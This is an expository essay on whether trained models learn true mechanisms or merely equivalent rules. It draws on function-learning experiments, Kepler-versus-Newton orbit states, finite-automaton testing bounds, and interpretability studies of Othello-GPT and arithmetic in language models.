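Good extrapolation rules out many heuristics, but different rules can still give the same right answers on new cases. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1990s while studying how people learn the relation between two quantities. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, called extrapolation the "sine qua non" for abstraction. Yet the model that best described their participants stored examples and applied a simple rule to them only when it had to produce an answer.

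In one experiment, 108 students were taught an invented relation between the amount of a substance and the arousal it causes. On each trial, a bar showed the amount, from 0 to 100, and the student predicted the arousal, from 0 to 250. The computer then showed the correct answer. One group learned the straight line y = 2.2x + 30, another an exponential curve that flattens out toward 200, and another the hill-shaped curve y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12. All 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70. The test gave no feedback and used 15 amounts between 1 and 29, 15 inside the training range, and 15 between 71 and 99.

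On new amounts inside the training range, the students missed by 3.2 units on average, not much more than the 2.4 at the end of training. Outside it, most of them gave answers far beyond any they had seen and followed the general shape of the function, but their average predictions were too low for the line and too high for both curves. The students also differed in ways that training had not revealed. Of the 36 who learned the hill, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five extrapolated only at the low end, and two repeated answers from training.

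DeLosh and colleagues compared four models, fitting each to the last 50 training trials and then predicting the test answers without further adjustment. A model that learns a polynomial followed the line and the hill more faithfully than the students did. A version that works with logarithms strayed from the functions, but sometimes in the wrong direction. A model that only stores associations between amounts and answers hardly left the range of the trained answers. The best overall fit came from a hybrid called EXAM. It stores the same associations, finds the stored amount xᵢ that is closest to the new amount x, and continues from there along the local slope:

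answer = y(xᵢ) + (x − xᵢ) × [y(xᵢ₊₁) − y(xᵢ₋₁)] / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

At the edge of the training range, xᵢ takes the place of the missing neighbour.

For example, some of the students who learned the hill saw only eight amounts, the two largest being 64 and 69.5, with correct answers of 193.7 and 178.3. If EXAM stored these pairs perfectly, it would answer 121 for an amount of 90, where the correct answer is 77. A learner that repeats the nearest stored answer would give 178. So EXAM overshoots, as the students did.

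On the straight line, however, the same learner would be exactly right everywhere, because the slope between any two stored points is 2.2. A tester who used only the line could not distinguish it from someone who had worked out the formula, however far the test went beyond the training range. (EXAM reproduced the students' low answers on the line only with settings that left the outermost examples poorly learned.)

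DeLosh and colleagues mention in a footnote that a rival model makes essentially the same predictions as EXAM, so the two are hard to tell apart from extrapolation curves. The rival learns the function's slopes during training, whereas EXAM does nothing abstract until a question requires extrapolation. *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation* (McDaniel and Busemeyer, 2005) later gave the rule-based models more realistic ways of learning and compared the models on extrapolation, the course of learning, and which functions people find hardest. EXAM did best again. But other experiments found people who extrapolate along curves, which EXAM's straight-line rule can't do. Some newer accounts use Gaussian processes, which can be described as either rule-based or similarity-based.

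A small case shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin to some training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). The best slope is w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², and the answer to a new input x is

wx = Σ yᵢ × (xᵢx / Σxⱼ²).

Someone using the left side learns a slope and can forget the examples. Someone using the right side keeps all the examples and averages their answers, with weights that depend on how each xᵢ relates to x. Both get the same result for every input, so even testing them on every possible input would not show who was using a rule.

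### Kepler and Newton share their states

Something similar is true of the two descriptions of an orbit. Take a planet of negligible mass around a star of known mass M, and write μ for GM. Let r be the planet's position relative to the star and v its velocity. In Newtonian terms these are the whole state. They also determine the ellipse:

1/a = 2/|r| − |v|²/μ

e = (|v|²/μ − 1/|r|) r − ((r·v)/μ) v.

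Here a is the semimajor axis. The vector e points from the star to the closest point of the orbit, and its length is the eccentricity. The planet's position gives its place on the ellipse, and its velocity gives its direction of travel. Conversely, the ellipse and the planet's place on it give its position, and the first equation then gives its speed. The velocity points along the ellipse in the direction of travel.

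For example, suppose a planet is 1 AU from a star like the Sun and moves at right angles to the line between them at 6.88 AU per year, a little faster than the Earth. Then |v|²/μ is 1.2, so the semi-major axis a is 1.25 AU and the eccentricity is 0.2. Anyone who knows this ellipse and that the planet is at its closest point to the star can calculate the original distance of 1 AU and speed of 6.88 AU per year.

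Two histories that share a Newtonian state therefore share a Keplerian one, and two that differ in one differ in the other. If b is the function that converts Newton's state into Kepler's, any answer g(φ(x)) that depends on the first can be rewritten as g(b⁻¹(b(φ(x)))), which depends only on the second. Splitting errors and merging errors then fall on exactly the same pairs, and no test of whether states are equal can tell which description a model uses. If the star's mass is unknown, the planet's timetable supplies it, because the period and the semimajor axis together determine the mass. (A test of equality could still catch a learner that used only the shape of the ellipse and ignored the planet's place on it.)

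A tester can separate Kepler from Newton only by assuming which states are similar or which functions of the state are simple. For example, two planets 1 AU from a star like the Sun, moving in the same direction with |v|²/μ of 1.90 and 1.95, differ in speed by only 1.3%, but their semimajor axes are 10 and 20 AU. A learner that gives similar answers for similar positions and velocities would treat the planets alike, while one that compares ellipses might not. The orbit probe of Vafa and colleagues can detect such differences because it compares distances between answers and uses labels that are simple in Newton's terms. A model could therefore score low even if it has all the information in the state, because it is biased toward other functions of that state.

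Liu and colleagues' test also depended on a choice of functions, because they used linear probes to tell Newtonian networks from Keplerian ones. Probes of unlimited complexity would have recovered both descriptions from a network that fully encoded either one. The distinction may still matter in practice, because a learner with few labels will probably find the shorter formula sooner. The acceleration is μ/|r|² in Newton's terms and μ(1 + ε cos θ)²/(a²(1 − ε²)²) in Kepler's, where ε is the eccentricity and θ is the angle from the closest point.

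Another option is to change the physics. If gravity fell off as 1/r^2.1 instead of 1/r², the long axis of a nearly circular orbit would turn by about 19.5° on each circuit, so the planet would no longer retrace a fixed ellipse. A network trained on ordinary gravity would fail at first whatever it had learned, because it would have no information that the law had changed. It is more useful to measure how many examples the network needs to adjust. Adding a second planet heavy enough to disturb the first would not require a new law, because Newton's law already covers the extra pull.

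### How many cases are enough?

A finite number of tests can fail to distinguish even rules that disagree about what happens next. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any finite-state machine and any finite set of experiments on it, another finite-state machine would give the same results in all of them but a different result in some further experiment. If the longest test of the walker on the five-position line has 100 moves, the other machine could track the position correctly, count the moves, and ignore the walls after the hundredth.

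Moore also showed that a tester may be unable to find out which state a machine started in, because an experiment changes the state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes a machine whose starting state cannot be determined by any experiment, even though its states all differ in their behaviour. This is less of a problem with a trained network, because a tester can make a fresh copy for every test.

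A limit on the number of states makes a finite test conclusive. Suppose the true automaton has m states and the model has at most n. We pool the states of both machines and sort them into two groups, those that accept and those that reject. We then split any group in which the same move takes two members to different groups, and repeat until no group splits. Each round of splitting adds at least one group to the original two, and there can't be more groups than states, so there are at most m + n − 2 rounds. Any difference between the two machines therefore shows up in some sequence of at most m + n − 2 moves.

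The walker's automaton has six states, including "reject". If the model has at most ten states, a tester needs all sequences of up to 14 moves, which is about 7.2 million. If it has at most 100, the tester needs all sequences of up to 104 moves, which is more than 10⁴⁹. Choosing the tests more cleverly helps, but a model with many spare states can still behave correctly until it receives one particular sequence. A network whose activity consists of 1,000 16-bit numbers has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, so this kind of bound is useless for real networks.

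He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, use a different bound and ask when short examples are enough to determine a rule for inputs of every length. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quus" that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A child who has only added numbers below 57 can't tell from those examples whether the rule is addition or quus.

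A learner's situation, as He and Wu define it, is everything its next action depends on. If the situation includes a running count, long inputs produce new counts, and the training examples don't determine what the learner should do with them. But if the possible situations and actions are finite in number, so are the possible rules. Each wrong rule has a shortest input on which it fails, so a learner that is right on every input up to the greatest of these lengths will also be right on any longer input that fits in its memory.

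Their experiment on binary addition shows how much experience this can take. Sums of up to nine symbols include every situation the correct procedure has to handle. He and Wu trained networks that had a built-in memory made of repeating cycles, so that only the controller had to learn. Networks trained on sums of up to ten symbols got those sums right but had learned a kind of quus, with more mistakes in the higher digits of longer sums. Networks trained on sums of up to twenty symbols added between 99.2% and 100% of pairs of hundred-digit binary numbers exactly.

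Nine or ten symbols were not enough because a learner can get short sums right without the mechanism, for example by storing the whole input in spare states. He and Wu prove that if the right procedure needs k states and the learner has K, ruling out every wrong rule may take examples of length K/k − 1 or more. With 4 states needed and 400 available, that is a length of at least 99. Extra capacity makes a network easier to train, but it also gives the network more ways to pass without the mechanism.

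They also found a way to expose some wrong rules without longer inputs. They gave some networks the number of the current step, then changed that number while keeping the rest of the input the same. On modular arithmetic, where the step number is irrelevant, this changed 33% to 55% of the answers. At a length of 500, the same networks got only 29% to 67% right. On three other tasks, including reversing a string, the networks ignored the number and stayed exact at that length.

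### Programs that predict well with the wrong terms

Like the rival machines in these proofs, which can seem contrived, scientific models that pass demanding tests often differ from the true system. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave nine language models 80 simulated systems with unknown equations, many of which involved hidden quantities. A model could request experiments within a budget and write a program to describe the system, and the benchmark fitted the coefficients. The researchers then scored the program on experiments the model had never seen, including starting conditions outside the ordinary range, interventions, and runs up to ten times longer than usual. For systems without randomness, a program passed if, in its worst group of tests, its error was below a tenth of the system's own variation.

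The strongest model, GPT 6 Astra, solved 48 of the systems, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The tests rejected many programs that fitted the data: of the 321 working programs that failed on systems without randomness, 163 had closely reproduced the results of the experiments the models ran. But 224 of the 230 programs that passed had different terms from the true program.

| Passing program, relative to the true one | Programs |
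|---|---|
| Same terms | 6 |
| Same dependencies between quantities, different terms | 171 |
| Dependencies added or missing | 28 |
| Different number of hidden quantities | 25 |

Some of the 224 may be the true equations written another way. But 105 of the passing programs can't be, because they lacked an exponential, logarithm, hyperbolic tangent or sine that the true program used and had nothing that could replace it exactly. The tolerance explains more of the passes. Only 115 of the 230 would have passed with a limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1, so many of them are good approximations rather than equivalent rules.

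In one ecological system, GPT 6 Astra correctly worked out that two hidden resources drove the two populations, and its program passed with an error of 0.091. But it was wrong about which population used up which resource. That mistake may not matter for forecasting, but an ecologist who asked what the species compete for would get the wrong answer.

Passing was still useful evidence that a program had the true dependencies, though far from enough to identify the mechanism. Of the submitted programs with the true dependencies, 47% passed, compared with 17% of the others, so a pass multiplied the odds that a program had them by about 2.8.

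### A wrong rule can extrapolate without getting worse

A wrong rule doesn't always cause the fall in accuracy outside the training range that testers often look for. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports a case without one, in a toy simulation of a software project with a backlog, bugs and "debt" (shortcuts that cause more bugs later). A language model saw 1,000 transitions, each consisting of a state, a randomly chosen action and the next state, and wrote a program for the rules. The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions on test cases that covered the rules' special cases, and on cases at ten times the scale.

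| Method | Ordinary scale | Ten times the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Program written from transitions | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Neural network trained on transitions | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Copying the nearest stored transition | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Program written from a description of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the ordinary scale, the program written from transitions was hardly better than the neural network. It kept its accuracy at the larger scale because a program that adds a fixed amount to the debt adds the same amount whether the debt is 3 or 3,000. If the amount is wrong, or the program leaves out the effect of debt on bugs, it makes the same mistake at every scale. A steady score therefore shows that a rule has a general form, but judging whether it is the right rule requires looking at how high the score is.

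Two other language models did no better, scoring 0.43 and 0.33. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the effect of debt on bugs is only visible when debt is high, and random actions rarely produce high debt. They then tested a simple procedure that starts with 108 candidate rules and eliminates those that contradict the observations. With random actions, it never identified two of the five hidden rules within its budget. With actions chosen to divide the remaining candidates, it found the right rule after 11.2 transitions on average.

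The choice of actions matters just as much in testing. With 10,000 stored transitions, the method that copies the nearest one reproduced all eight 20-step test runs without an error, but it got only 30% of the special cases right. Actions in the test runs were chosen in the same random way as in the training data, so the method had already stored almost every transition in them.

### Actions the training policy did not choose

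*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a predictor that learns from a single *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, may not learn what the actions do. Suppose the recorded walker always goes right until it reaches position 5 and then stays there. The predictor receives the current position and the next move, and has to predict the new position. The rule "add one, up to a maximum of 5" is right on every recording, including held-out ones, although it ignores the move. Given position 3 and a move to the left, it would answer 4.

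In general, let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy chooses a in s. A predictor that ignores the action can still learn

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s), summed over the actions a.

Where the policy always chooses the same action, the shortcut gives the same result as T for that action, so training does not discourage it. Even if every state and every action appears in the data, many combinations of the two may be missing, and the data do not determine the answers for those.

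Nam and colleagues created eight test tasks from four existing simulations. In one of the originals, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Expert players who are far from the block nearly always move toward it. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to avoid the block. Each position and movement is familiar, but the combinations are unusual, and a model trained on images of Push-T did poorly. The researchers also changed the actions while keeping the state fixed, and the predictions changed less where the experts' behaviour was most predictable. This fits the argument, though low sensitivity to actions does not by itself prove that a prediction is wrong.

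Poor vision explains only some of the failures. When Nam and colleagues supplied the true state instead of images, planning held up in the variants that required only free movement but got worse in those that required contact between objects, where prediction errors often grew ten to a thousand times larger. So a model can receive the right state and still lack the right rule for what happens next.

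The forced detours in Manhattan were a test of this kind, because a driver who always takes the shortest route would not have chosen those turns. A tester can similarly give a planet a kick by changing its velocity halfway through a simulated orbit. The planet then follows a new ellipse. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions should make errors until most of those positions come after the kick, while a network that uses only the last two should recover almost immediately. Liu and colleagues write that a Newtonian model "decouples the rule from the history", and a kick would test for this directly in the forecasts.

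### When is an equivalent rule the mechanism?

If two automata agree on every possible sequence of inputs, there is largely no difference left between their rules. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two machines that accept the same sequences reduce to the same smallest automaton, however many redundant states they have. A program with an extra hidden quantity and exactly the right behaviour should therefore count as having the mechanism, at least for someone who only wants to know what the system will do. But the behaviour must be right on every possible sequence, including those the training policy would never produce, and a finite test can only make it plausible that it is.

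Whether two rules are equivalent also depends on which changes are allowed. Newton's law and Kepler's rules for the shape and timing of an orbit make the same predictions for one light planet around one star, but their predictions differ once a second, heavy planet is added. So it makes sense to specify the relevant changes first, and to call a rule the mechanism for that purpose only if it stays correct under all of them. In the ecological example, the program's mistake about the resources matters once someone plans to replace one of the populations with a species that eats something else.

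Some people may want a stricter standard, under which a model has the mechanism only if it reaches the answer by the same steps as the system, or has separate parts for the separate causes. Applying this standard to the two ways of fitting a line through the origin requires altering the learner itself, because they give identical answers to every question. If a tester deletes one of the stored examples after fitting, only the learner that still uses the examples will change its answers.

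## Can looking inside the network settle the question?

The programmer of a line-fitting program can easily delete a stored example because they know where the examples are. Nobody knows in advance where a trained network stores the walker's position, or whether it stores it at all, so researchers have to find the position before they can change it.

Suppose we cut a network in two at some layer. The first half turns the input x into a list of numbers z, and the second half turns z into the output. The state φ(x) is *readable* if some simple function d, the probe, recovers it from z, so that d(z) = φ(x). It is *causal* if changing z so that d(z) equals another state also changes the output to what the mechanism would give for that state. It is *causally complete* if the output depends on z only through d(z), so that the output is g(d(z)) for some function g.

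If the state is readable and causally complete on every input, the output is g(φ(x)), which rules out splitting errors. A network can meet the weaker conditions and still split:

| Network for the walker | Position readable | Editing the position changes the output | Splitting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the position but predicts from the last move | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predicts from the position and the last move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
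| Predicts from the position alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Looks up the right answer in a complete list | No | Nothing to edit | No |

So a readable state and poor extrapolation can easily both be true.

### When does a readable state mean something?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model starts from readability. They require the researcher to fix in advance which functions count as simple enough to use as probes, for example all linear ones. Otherwise the probe could work out the board itself, as a complete Othello program would from a list of moves alone.

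Two more conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function recovers the state from the input. The walker's position does not meet this condition because it equals 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's. That is a linear function of the input if each step has a separate 0-or-1 entry for each move, so a linear probe could find the position even in a network that had learned nothing.

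A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function recovers the state from the output. On a line of three positions, the legal moves identify the position, so it is unsurprising to find the position represented near the network's output.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's example of a causal but incomplete model is a network that predicted the next letter of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. Researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that neuron's value, but mood alone doesn't determine the next letter. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for *local* world models, which work only for some inputs. They suspect that general-purpose systems contain local models at best.

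A purely behavioural definition, like the one behind the continuation test, classifies some systems differently from the internal definition. The complete list in the table passes the behavioural definition but has no world model in the internal sense. A network that predicts from the position and the last move fails the behavioural definition, even though the position can be read from inside the network and causally affects its predictions. The internal definition also leaves out the effects of actions, so a network can satisfy it by tracking the position correctly while putting the right-hand wall in the wrong place.

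### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%.

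They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. The best probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on a network with random weights.

To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed one disk with the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or wrong move as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. Edits also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors instead of 2.59). This is strong evidence that the step from board to legal moves extends beyond the training data, but it doesn't test whether the earlier step, from the list of moves to the board,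 does too.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong targets. The network records whether a disk belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, and a linear function can't combine the two in the way required. With "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the targets, linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% for the colours. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity changed its moves as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edits had.

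How impressive are these percentages? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared them with what a probe could get from the moves without working out any flips. A summary of who placed each disk, and when, was enough to predict 80% of the squares. The linear probe for colours scored 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network computes flips. Garg measures a probe's contribution as

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

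where the floor is the score from the simple summary and the ceiling, here 1, is the score possible from the full input. The linear probe for ownership recovered 92% of this gap. The comparison puts a number on the "learned" condition, and the ownership result passes it comfortably.

A probe can read most of the board correctly even when the model does poorly on the continuation test, because errors on single squares add up. For Othello-GPT's twin, trained on championship games, the best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. If such errors were independent, the whole board would be right only about 0.2% of the time, which is consistent with the twin's compression score of 0.00. For Othello-GPT itself, which scored 0.98, the probe evidence and the continuation test agree.

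### Does everything pass through the board?

If Othello-GPT always worked out the board first and the legal moves from it, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked each layer and found that, from about the 30th move, the network often had all the legal moves correct at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common toward the end of the game, and the pattern remained when they required only the squares that make a move legal to be correct. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game. The results are evidence against causal completeness, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board.

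In 2024, researchers traced parts of the computation to single neurons. One neuron roughly follows the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, in which case later layers correct the result. Another 610 neurons each detect arrangements that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network combines many independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

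*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues this work by using decision trees to find neurons that follow rules about the board. It still describes the network as updating an internal board and then using it to predict moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extends the search for such a board to seven language models trained on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovers it with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

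"World model" and "bag of heuristics" can both describe the same network, since the first term refers to what it computes and the second to how. A move in Othello is legal if any of about a thousand arrangements is present, so a network with a correct detector for each would follow the rule exactly. Only the rules that sometimes give the wrong answer, like the one for A4, are heuristics in the usual sense. The transformer architecture may also leave few alternatives to a collection of separate rules. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as the game has moves, and Othello-GPT has eight.

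To tell whether a network has learned a general rule for flips or separate local rules, one could train it on games in which a certain line of flips never occurs in one corner but occurs everywhere else. A network with the general rule should handle that corner correctly, while one with local rules should fail there. Removing a quarter of the openings was a weaker test, because most local patterns would still have appeared in the remaining games.

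### Arithmetic in language models

The same dispute exists over how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the swap made the model less likely to answer 158 or more likely to answer 38, the component mattered.

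Nikankin and colleagues identified components that accounted for 96% of the smaller Llama model's performance when all other activity was replaced with averages. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, and 91% of these matched simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to remainders or to patterns of digits. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers.

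Such rules can still give an exact answer when combined. For example, 158 is the only number from 150 to 180 that leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 10 and 2 when divided by 3. But a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with much larger results, so this method should fail where training provided no suitable neurons, while column addition would still work.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. The algorithmic camp has since gained some support from *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which reports groups of neurons that each produce one digit of the answer. Intervening on a group selectively affected its digit. This suggests more structure than an unordered bag of rules, though the same neurons could fit both descriptions.

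In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied why a model may solve a sum in one form and fail on it in another, which is a kind of splitting error. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons overlapped substantially across the three forms. Copying the shared neurons' activity from a correct run into a failed run of the same calculation repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

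Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from differences in activity within machinery that all the forms share. That seems right for the later layers, but it doesn't show where the mistake began. The answer can already be read from those layers, so copying their activity may just copy the answer. The model may have gone wrong earlier, for example by misreading the numbers in a word problem.

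### Reading, editing and full supervision compared

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) applied several of these measurements to the same agents. Each agent influences a hidden automaton. At every step a symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and gets a reward only if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

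Because the automaton is known, Allchin could compare the reward with the best possible reward and use a linear probe to look for the true state. The probe's score is (accuracy − m) / (1 − m), where m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Allchin also trained the same type of network to report the state directly. These supervised networks did so almost perfectly, which shows that the design can hold the state, so a design limit would not explain a failed probe.

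The main test used 153 random automata. In 103 of them, no symbol ever takes two different states to the same next state. A walker on a ring has this property, so an observer who loses track of its position can't work it out from later moves. In the table, a state counts as recovered if the probe's score is at least 0.5, and a reward counts as good if it is at least 85% of the best possible.

| Automata | State not recovered | State recovered, poor reward | State recovered, good reward |
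|---|---|---|---|
| States never merge (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Others (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

When a more flexible probe replaced the linear one, 103 of the 106 failures remained. Only two of the 106 agents' tasks had both a missing state and a good reward, so agents could succeed without the state but rarely did.

Allchin also edited the activity along the direction the probe had found and compared the effect with that of equally large edits in random directions. This control matters because any large enough disturbance can change what a network does. In seven agents given extra training on the state, edits along the probe's direction produced the predicted action 32% to 68% of the time, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits.

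Agents trained on reward alone were less consistent. On one task where the state was readable, the figure ranged from 4% to 47% across five training runs, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Two of the five runs were no better than random. So although the networks shared a design and a task, and the state was readable in all of them, it detectably affected the actions in only some.

### Grades of evidence from an oscillator

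In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark propose four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, that a transformer uses a particular method. Each concerns the method's intermediate results, such as the slope w when a learner predicts y = wx. The weakest evidence is that w can be read from the network's activity. Stronger evidence is that networks that predict better encode w more clearly, and stronger still is that w explains most of the variation in the activity. The strongest evidence is that editing w changes the output predictably.

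They applied the criteria to transformers trained on a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, which obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0,

where x is the displacement, γ the damping and ω₀ the natural frequency. Of several candidate methods, one met all four criteria best. It multiplies the current position and velocity by a matrix, e^(AΔt), to get the next ones, where Δt is the time step and

A = [0, 1; −ω₀², −2γ],

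with a semicolon between the rows.

Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers use methods physicists would recognise. But e^(AΔt) is the four-number matrix that maps one observation to the next, and a network could estimate it from earlier steps without computing the damping γ or the frequency ω₀. One could test this by changing the time step partway through a sequence and giving the network the new value. A network that had learned γ and ω₀ could calculate the new matrix immediately, while one that had only fitted the old matrix would need new observations.

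Most editing experiments measure only the next output, but a world model also needs rules for moving from state to state. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a correction lasts in models that generate video-game images from their own earlier predictions. In one case, copying in activity computed from the real image raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction. The benefit lasted to some extent in all nine combinations of model and game, but shrank over time in five. An edit that works for one step is therefore weak evidence that the model will carry the new state forward correctly.

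### Which disagreements can experiments settle?

Suppose a probe can read the walker's position after both "R" and "R S", but the network gives different answers for the two histories. A researcher can copy the part of the activity that encodes the position from one run into the other. If the answers now agree, the network had encoded the position differently in the two runs, and the probe had missed the difference. If they still disagree, something else is the cause, and copying the part that encodes the last move would show whether the network relies on that move. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar for Manhattan. They strengthened the signal for the current intersection, which removed about a third of the shortfall in compression, so a weak signal explains some of the errors but probably not all.

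When a network fails after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned copy is the one to edit. In the Othello probe, for instance, one could edit the network's internal representation of the board and see whether its new labels change to match. If they don't, but its move predictions on the original task do, the network has a usable board representation that the new task doesn't use. If neither changes, fine-tuning may have damaged the representation, which one can check by repeating the edit on the network from before fine-tuning.

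A case where the state seems to be missing is harder to settle. A more flexible probe may find it, and Nanda and colleagues' change of targets shows how easily a researcher can look for the wrong quantity. If the model also passes every continuation test, it must contain the information in some form, because one can work out the state from the sequences it accepts. The remaining disagreement, about how simple a probe has to be, is a matter of definition. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical network that calculates the gravitational force between two bodies and has a neuron whose activity is the square of their distance. A linear probe can perfectly read the squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses, but can only approximate the distance itself.
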